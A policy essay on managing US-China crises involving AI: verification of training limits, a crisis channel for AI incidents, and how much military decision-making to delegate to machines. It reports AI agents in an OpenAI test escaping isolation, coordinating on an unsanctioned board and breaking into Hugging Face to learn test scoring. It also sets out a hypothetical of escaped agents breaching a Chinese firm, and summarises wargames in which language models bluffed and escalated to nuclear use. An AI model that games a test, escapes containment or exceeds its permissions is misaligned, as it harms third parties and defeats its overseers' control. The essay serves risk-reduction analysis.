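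A list of warning signs misleads people who do not know how often the signs appear in normal times. Suppose analysts watch for 30 signs that a rival is about to sabotage an AI programme, and each has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in any ordinary week. If the signs are independent, five or more will appear in about nine weeks a year, even if the rival is planning nothing. Analysts should record how often each sign appears over at least several quiet months before they use the list in a crisis. They should also reward officers for reporting that they found nothing, which RYAN did not do.

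### Letting a rival look

Governments can reduce these errors by showing each other evidence that is hard to fake. In nuclear arms control, physical measurements could provide it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network produces its answers, but not well enough for experts on both sides to accept the result as proof that a model is harmless.

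**Site inspection** is the method governments know best, from decades of nuclear agreements. Inspectors in a data centre could count chips, read power meters and seal equipment, but to tell what the chips were computing, they would need to see the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. They would also learn the layout of the power and cooling systems, which would be useful to a saboteur.

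**Checks built into chips** reveal less. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a coded question from a computer at a known location. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can travel faster than light. Engineers could introduce this check fairly soon. Proving what a chip has computed is much harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later rerun parts of the training and check whether the results match. This is still a research proposal, and it would miss any chips a government had hidden. There is also little trust in features built into chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off features in its H20 chips, and the company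 denied that they had any back doors.

**Confidential verification by AI** would use an AI as the inspector. It would examine both sides' secrets inside a sealed system, answer agreed questions such as "Did this run exceed the limit?" and then be erased. A single yes or no reveals very little, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish among about a million possibilities, so the two governments would have to limit the questions as well as the answers. This is the least mature of the four methods. Both sides would have to trust the AI, the machine it ran on and the erasure, and either side might find a way to fool the AI.

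**Notice of large training runs** could start almost at once. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. From 2023 until early 2025, the US government required American developers to report training runs above a certain amount of computing, so companies know how to prepare such reports. A notice would reveal few technical secrets, since it need only include a date, a place and an approximate size. But a saboteur would learn from it when an attack would do the most damage, which is a good reason to keep the notice general. A state could also fail to give notice of its most dangerous project. The other side could check the notices it received against satellite images and power use, and ask about any busy large site for which it had received no notice.

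Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures as another tool. These measures aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what either side may build. Giving notice of training runs is one such measure.

### The case against agreements that nobody can check

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing would sign an AI agreement in order to cheat. They say American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. China is also behind, so a rule that nominally slowed everyone down would help it catch up. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles without suffering for it, and Dodge and Hochberg consider the Soviet Union's arms control record little better.

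They also doubt that inspection could work even in principle, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud computing and expertise, and to move as fast as it can.

This is a strong argument against promises about how a government will use its models, but a weaker one against limits on large data centres, because Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible part of the problem. Their own policy depends on finding smuggled chips, and a government that could reliably find them would also be better at catching violations of those limits. By their account, other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so that case doesn't show that violations are impossible to detect.

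The more an honest state would lose if the other side cheated, the more checking an agreement needs. Suppose the United States would gain 10 from a cap on training if China kept it and lose 40 if China secretly broke it. The United States should sign only if it thinks the chance of undetected cheating is below 20 per cent, which today's methods probably cannot guarantee. Now suppose it would gain 2 from an exchange of notices if China were honest and lose 1 if China were not. It should sign even if the chance of cheating is as high as 65 per cent, provided that American officials do not relax because no notice has arrived.

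## Setting up and using a crisis channel

A crisis channel is a line of communication that two governments keep open for emergencies, with people at each end who know what to do with a message. Governments can take their time exchanging notices of training runs, but if an American company's AI breaks into a Chinese network, officials in Washington may have only hours to explain the intrusion before leaders in Beijing decide what it means.

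In a private message, a government can admit a mistake without humiliating itself at home, ask a question and get an answer, or pass on technical details that criminals would exploit if it published them. It can also make a concession that it would deny in public. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey within months if Moscow kept this secret. But a private message is easy to send and does not bind the sender, so the recipient needs some other reason to believe it.

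### Slow telegrams and unanswered calls

The day before that meeting, Nikita Khrushchev had sent President Kennedy a long letter that hinted at a settlement. The State Department received the last part of it nearly twelve hours after it reached the American embassy in Moscow. By the next morning Khrushchev had broadcast tougher terms on the radio. A Western Union messenger on a bicycle carried Dobrynin's reports from his embassy. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on Radio Moscow because the diplomatic route was too slow.

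In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. The link carried typed messages, which gave leaders more time to think and translators less chance to make mistakes than a telephone would have. Operators tested it every hour. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to find out what had happened. Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

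A fast link did not stop American and Soviet warships from harassing each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 therefore set rules in advance. It barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and required ships that shadowed a fleet to keep a safe distance. Captains had to announce manoeuvres with agreed signals, and each side had to give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered shipping. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. A Soviet captain who saw an American gun turn towards his ship now knew that it broke a rule, and could complain without involving the two countries' leaders.

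The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008, but American officials have had trouble getting through in a crisis. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, phoned Chinese officials for hours without an answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

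One common explanation for Beijing's failure to answer crisis calls is that Chinese officials have no authority to speak until their leaders have settled on a position. Another is that Beijing refuses calls deliberately, either to show displeasure or because it thinks a reliable channel would make American forces bolder near its coast. Better equipment would not solve either problem. Letting a duty officer confirm only that a message has arrived might help, since this would not commit Beijing to anything.

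### What the two governments have agreed on AI

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. The commitment to human control covered only that decision. It did not set up a crisis channel or limit how much of the information behind the decision could come from machines.

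Donald Trump's administration began with a different concern, that non-state groups could exploit the most powerful models. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol to prevent this, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks in New York between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. By September, Bessent said, the United States had made a broader proposal, that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

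Each government's account of the September agreement on AI is three sentences long. China's foreign ministry (2026), in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, lists "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the Chinese wording with the White House's, which puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and replaces "AI" throughout with "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

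The difference in names could matter, though the difference in dates hardly does. Researchers do not usually call today's models "superintelligence", so a Chinese official might conclude from the American text that Washington had promised nothing about them. The Trump administration clearly means AI in general, so one agreed sentence would clear this up. The two governments have left a similar difference unresolved before. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared their accounts of the May summit and found that they meant different things by "stability".

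The Chinese text deals with the armed forces separately. They are to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but no date is set. If a military AI system caused an incident before they concluded it, it would be unclear whether the AI channel covered the incident.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

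Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne reports that in the same interview he also said no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version is much narrower, since it would let a machine carry out minor operations alone. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls for closer contact, guarding against AI risks and keeping AI under human control, but does not single out military decisions. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained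 how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### What remains undefined

The published texts do not define the term "incident". The September agreement covers "AI incidents" of any size, while Bessent has spoken of serious incidents and of incidents that affect national security. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, argued in late September that the two sides had not agreed on who would decide whether a threat was serious. If each government decides for itself, it can choose not to report incidents that would embarrass it.

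The same commentary retells a CNN report about an incident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped it. The Pentagon would not comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. If the story is right, American officials probably would not have told Beijing about the mistake, because nothing had happened to the ship. But if troops had boarded, quickly admitting that the intelligence was false might have prevented a much worse quarrel.

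A Cold War agreement offers a model for a better definition. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. An AI version could cover any AI system that enters or damages computers in the other country without orders from its own government, and any AI error that sends military forces towards the other side. The word "unexplained" is worth keeping so that officials can send an alert before they know the cause.

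It is also unclear who would staff the channel. Bessent has led on the American side, but the Treasury does not run cyber defence, and according to Huxiu's commentary, there is no clear sign of who would run the Chinese end. Each government needs a desk that is open at all hours, with translators, engineers and someone who can reach its leaders. American officials know how to run one, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up centres to exchange notices about missiles and arms control in the late 1980s.

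Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A crisis channel should also work when either leader is asleep, ill or out of office. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

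The texts also do not set out what happens after an alert. At a minimum, the recipient should confirm receipt within a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes, and the sender should provide updates on a schedule. The two governments could also agree that sending an alert does not amount to admitting legal responsibility, since lawyers might otherwise delay the first message by a day.

### When AI agents break in without orders

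In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had stopped his team from using those models for defence. Roytburg reports that the team used an open model from China instead.

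Both companies are American, so no government had to explain the break-in to another. Suppose instead that an American company's AI agents get out of a test and break into a cloud-computing firm in Hangzhou, where they copy files and create new accounts. The firm's engineers see hundreds of intruders working together, all from American addresses. This looks like a state operation to Chinese officials, and some suspect the NSA is preparing a larger attack.

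Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes this danger from the Chinese side in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao argues that when trust is low, a government may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate act, and that AI leaves less time to check. Xiao's remedies include a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain, exercises that rehearse such failures, and talks on shared terms.

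American officials have rehearsed the victim's side of this problem in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran four times. Participants played the president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack. They treated rapid attribution as essential because their response depended on who was behind the attack. Many thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that if rogue AI agents were responsible, the agents might have spread too far for any response to work. Participants wanted faster technical analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan ready before the crisis.

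Chinese officials would face the same choice in the Hangzhou case, and American officials could help by sharing facts that no one in China can see, such as what the company had told its agents to do. But an American official who has heard only from the company cannot rule out that an intelligence agency was involved. Before denying that the government ordered the break-in, whoever sends the alert must be able to ask every agency that might have ordered it and get a truthful answer.

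### The first message

Officials should send the first message as soon as they know that the agents have reached China, even if they know little else. The table lists what the message should contain.

| Content | In the Hangzhou case | What could look like a cover story |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when | Agents from an American company's test entered a firm in Hangzhou at about 2 am, Beijing time | Chinese logs show that the agents arrived days earlier |
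| Who ordered it | Nobody in the US government, after checks with the military and intelligence agencies | The denial comes from an office that would not know |
| What is still happening | The company has shut down 940 agents and cannot account for 60 | Officials claim full control, and the break-ins continue |
| How to stop it | The addresses, accounts and software that the agents are using | The details cover only what Chinese engineers have already found |
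| What comes next | The company will keep all its records, and an update will follow in three hours | Officials ask Beijing to wait but give no time limit |
| What the sender asks for | Confirmation that the message has arrived | Officials ask how Chinese engineers detected the agents |

Chinese officials would have most reason to believe an alert that arrived before they had found the break-in themselves, because a government that had ordered the attack would rarely want to expose it while it was still working. Suppose the officials start out thinking it equally likely that Washington ordered the break-in and that the agents acted alone. Suppose they also expect an early alert 60 per cent of the time if the agents acted alone, but only 10 per cent of the time if Washington ordered the break-in. An early alert should then lower their estimate of the probability that Washington ordered it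 from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent.

If the message arrived only after Beijing had complained, it would be weaker evidence of innocence, because almost any government would deny responsibility by then. Chinese officials might expect such a message 90 per cent of the time from an innocent government and 80 per cent of the time from a guilty one. Receiving it would lower their estimate that Washington was responsible only from 50 to 47 per cent. American officials could therefore lose most of the message's value by spending a day perfecting the text.

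The details on how to stop the agents also help, even if Beijing doesn't trust the sender, because Chinese engineers can block the addresses and see whether the intrusions stop. The list should be in a form they can use with their own tools, given what happened when Hugging Face tried to rely on American models.

A true explanation may still sound absurd. If American officials said that 700 AI agents had broken into a company to find out how a test was being marked, a Chinese general might take it for a bad lie. The first message should therefore leave out the agents' motives unless Beijing asks, and should say which facts officials have confirmed and which they are still checking. If officials later withdraw a mistaken detail, they will seem to be changing their story. Independent investigators could support the American account, but they can be slow. METR did not publish its findings on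 the Hugging Face break-in until the following month. Letting Chinese experts question the company's engineers would be quicker, though the company would want to limit what they saw.

Past use of the channel will also affect whether Beijing believes the message. If the two governments had already used it for small incidents and the details had proved accurate, Chinese officials would have some reason to trust it in a large one. Regular use would also make an alert seem less alarming, because the first message after years of disuse might frighten people regardless of its content.

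### Stalling and deception

Sceptics can point to leaders who lied through private channels. In 1962, while Soviet ships were carrying missiles to Cuba, Khrushchev used a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, Georgi Bolshakov, to assure the Kennedys that the weapons were defensive. Bolshakov apparently did not know that this was false, so his sincerity was no evidence that it was true. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader.

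AI makes some of these lies easier. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame runaway agents, and the Hugging Face case has made that excuse more plausible. It could send an alert halfway through the attack, admit to a small part of it and ask the victim to wait a day while the rest continued. It could also learn from the victim's questions what the victim had detected.

Each side also has doubts about why the other wants to talk. In May, Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had called the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Officials who think their rival is talking out of weakness may see its alerts as attempts to buy time. Trump said on the day of the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where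 it is", so Chinese officials might also wonder whether the White House would give the channel much attention.

These are good reasons not to make defence depend on the channel. The firm in Hangzhou should disconnect its infected machines at once, whatever Washington tells Beijing. Chinese leaders should delay only retaliation, and only while waiting does not make China more vulnerable. If the agents are out of the network and the next update is due in three hours, waiting adds little risk. The case for waiting is much weaker if the attack is spreading through power stations and the promised update has not arrived.

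A government that lies through a crisis channel can also lose the use of it. After the Soviet missiles in Cuba were discovered, the Kennedys stopped relying on Bolshakov and turned to Dobrynin. The risk of losing the channel might deter a government that expected to need it again, but it would matter little to one that believed it was about to win the AI race permanently. An alert that arrives when one side is close to a breakthrough therefore needs more checking than the same alert at other times.

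## Deciding how much of a crisis to hand to machines

Chinese officials who agree to wait three hours for an American update still have to watch their networks, work out their options and be ready to act if the attack resumes. AI can help with all of these tasks, but it can also mislead the officials, and how much harm it could do depends on which task they give it.

| Job | How AI could calm a crisis | How it could make one worse |
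|---|---|---|
| Warning and targeting | It detects attacks sooner and rules out more false alarms | Old or false data lead to an error that nobody has time to find |
| Advice to leaders | It suggests options that tired people would miss | It recommends force because of its training or the wording of a question |
| Automatic response | It stops attacks that are too fast for people | It acts on a mistake before anyone can intervene |

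American and Chinese statements about human control mostly concern who gives the final order. A commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute cites the Stanford scholar Herbert Lin, who complains that phrases such as keeping humans "in the loop" are poorly defined. They often don't specify whether people must also assess the early-warning information behind a nuclear decision. A president could personally order retaliation for an attack that never happened, and this would be human control only in a formal sense.

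### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the handful of missiles it showed were far too few for a real first strike, and ground radar had not picked up any. He decided the system was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' false alarm.

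In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note that if Petrov had passed on the warning, Soviet leaders might have retaliated immediately. They might also have doubted it, as he did, so nobody knows how close the world came to war.

Petrov relied on his idea of how a nuclear war would begin. AI cannot learn this from past nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. But it can compare far more satellite and radar data than a person can in a few minutes, which should help it rule out errors like the one in 1983. The difficulty is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

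Suppose an old warning system raises ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch 95 per cent of them, so that 0.5 get through on average. A new system raises only one, but officers are so used to it being right that they have only a 40 per cent chance of catching the error. On average 0.6 now get through, so the more accurate system is slightly more dangerous. The new system is safer only if officers catch more than half of its false alarms. Commanders could help by including unannounced false alarms in exercises and checking who questions them.

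Earlier detection gives leaders more time, but other uses of AI reduce it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an incoming nuclear strike and weighing a response at about 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic missiles with AI-enabled guidance can steer around sensors, which could cut the window to less than ten minutes. Dependence on AI also creates a new target. Johnson describes a paradox in which a military's reliance on digital information gives its rival a reason to attack that information first, which gives the military a reason to strike before the information is lost.

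### AI targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran showed how much AI can speed up targeting. Newsweek reported that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to AI Frontiers, US forces hit more than 10,000 in four weeks. Even if 99.5 per cent of targets were correct, 10,000 strikes would hit 50 wrong places.

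On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the US air strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). More than 120 of the dead were reportedly children. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility as of September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

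AI's role in the strike is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also reported that an unreleased Pentagon review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells Bloomberg's story but mentions only AI in its headline. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

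David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that would not show that the human checked anything. An officer who approves a target after looking at the same outdated image as the software adds little protection.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI checks could help if they use newer or different data, but they will probably repeat the error if they rely on the same old files. There is also little evidence that AI makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

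The Minab strike came after the war had begun, so it is weak evidence of how such errors start wars. In a limited clash between the United States and China, however, an American missile that hit a school could look deliberate. American officials would have to persuade Beijing that it was a mistake before they knew how it had happened.

### Language models as advisers

Leaders might also ask AI what to do. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

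The best-known later study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

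Payne reported nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, meaning that at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns. AI Frontiers says the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which could suggest that nearly every decision was a launch. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

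| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row covers three instances of all-out war. Gemini chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

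The models bluffed in different ways. Claude's mild actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but its actions in the middle of the scale went beyond what it had announced 70 per cent of the time. In one game GPT-5.2 built a record of restraint over 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the next. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and had predicted a conventional attack.

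The players read each other fairly well until one of them changed its behaviour. They recognised signs of danger but still predicted restraint, much as human analysts have done. Threats did little to calm opponents, who de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action. Only the player that had an accident knew it was one, and some players considered exploiting their opponent's belief that it was deliberate. No player chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing.

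GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference. Still, the result is a warning for a contest over AI, in which officials might tell a model that a rival will finish a decisive system within days.

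#### Did the rules cause the escalation?

In Payne's game, the side that took the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models also had no citizens to lose. Under those rules, frequent escalation may partly reflect competent play.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence for this objection. In its simulations, AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The countries avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the lack of assigned goals or the free choice of moves explains why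 their results differ from Payne's. Other researchers attribute escalation to the models' training data, which contain much more about nuclear threats than about backing down.

If goals are the cause, that should not reassure governments, because they have goals in every crisis. An official who asks a model how to stop China from taking control of Taiwan has given it a goal, and might get a very different answer by asking how to end the crisis without war.

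Later tests also suggest that wording matters. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and collected more than 108,000 actions from several models. Framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation, and the results also varied with the model's origin. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt's language by giving a model the same nine rounds of worsening conflict and asking only for the tenth move. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

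A model may also repeat historical events regardless of the situation it is given. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened in the game. An adviser should therefore ask a model the same question several times, varying the goals, deadlines and languages. If the recommendation changes from peace talks to missile strikes, it depends more on how the question was asked than on the crisis.

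### When machines respond by themselves

Some attacks move too fast for people to approve each response. But if both sides automate their responses, the two systems might react to each other before anyone understands what is happening. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a country could not reverse the deaths and destruction from an exchange of missiles.

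*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which imaginary future forces included many autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems then led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

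For example, a Chinese captain might slow down and turn slightly away to show that he does not want a fight. An American officer could recognise the gesture, but a system programmed to fire at any ship within ten kilometres would register only that the ship was still too close. Programmers could program the system to recognise that gesture, but people in a crisis often improvise new ones.

The game is weak evidence about real machines, because people had to imagine how the systems would behave. It is better evidence that leaders may hand over control to look determined, even if they do not need the speed.

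### Does giving up control make a threat more credible?

Thomas Schelling explained why this might work with the example of two drivers racing towards each other, where the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automatic launch system would be an extreme way of tying one's hands, because it would likewise take away a leader's choice to back down.

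The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and could not reach the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. Russia reportedly still has the system. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

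Schwartz and Horowitz tested Schelling's logic in three experiments. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a vague warning from Putin not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. In some versions he would decide whether to launch, while in others a computer would launch automatically. The 117 members of the UK Parliament in the third experiment read both kinds of threat.

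| Participants | Was the automated threat more believable? | Did it make people less willing to defy Russia? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

The second and third experiments used milder wording and omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The politicians put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39 per cent whether or not a computer controlled it. They may have been less willing to defy the automated threat because they felt less sure of their estimate, or because they thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

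These results give some support to Schelling's idea, but participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real rival would have to find that out for itself, and might suspect that Putin had kept a secret off switch. Hiding an off switch in software is much easier than faking a missing steering wheel.

A more believable threat can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose a rival crosses a state's red line in 20 per cent of crises, and a leader in full control would then use nuclear weapons 10 per cent of the time, so that nuclear war follows in 2 per cent of crises. An automatic system would respond every time. Even if it halved the chance that the rival crossed the line, nuclear war would follow in 10 per cent of crises, and false alarms would add to that. To avoid increasing the danger, the system would have to keep the rival from crossing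 the line in all but fewer than 2 per cent of crises. A reckless leader might still accept the greater risk for a better chance of winning the dispute.

Automation can also weaken the assurance that a threat needs. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that autonomy and speed may make threats more credible but undermine reassurance if nobody can halt the punishment. In the first experiment, participants put the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 percentage points higher when a computer was in control, though the politicians saw no clear difference.

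### The case for worrying about people instead

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that automatic nuclear war is a distraction. It says no political leader would give up the most important decision of their life, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power with a machine. One study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions. The essay predicts that AI will make war more likely in other ways, by intensifying the arms race, encouraging miscalculation and leaving people less time to think.

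This is convincing about the launch order, at least for the United States and China, but less so about advice. A leader who would never let a chatbot decide may still read a briefing that a chatbot helped write, and the briefing could contain an error like the reported one about the Chinese cargo ship.

*Algorithmic Stability* describes a CSIS game, held in early 2023, in which AI had little effect on how people handled a crisis. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, defended an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers told some players, chosen at random, how advanced the rival's military AI was and left the others uncertain. In the first round each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Most players combined diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures.

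The game had so few players that only a very large difference would have shown up. It varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, and gave them no AI advice or automatic weapons of their own. It is evidence against the idea that a rival's AI will panic experienced officials, but it does not show that handing decisions to machines is safe. CSIS itself warns that a state attacking a rival's networks must take care not to blind the rival and so set off an automatic nuclear response.

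Lonergan doubts that AI has any single effect on deterrence. Better information about a rival's forces and intentions could prevent a war caused by misunderstanding, if the data and software are reliable. AI could also make deception easier, which might discourage a first strike by leaving the attacker unsure where the other side's weapons are.

### Setting the limits in advance

A government can decide what to delegate to machines by comparing the harm from waiting for a person to decide with the harm from a machine's mistake. The table applies this comparison to a crisis over an AI laboratory.

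| Task | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the laboratory's own infected computers | Automatic | Waiting lets the attack spread, and staff can reconnect them later |
| Shooting down drones over the site | Automatic in a small area, with a person able to stop it | Seconds matter, but a civilian aircraft might stray into the area |
| Working out who attacked | AI suggests an answer and people check it against separate evidence | Blaming the wrong country could start a second conflict |
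| Hacking the attacker in return | A person decides each time | Waiting usually costs little, and the damage may spread |
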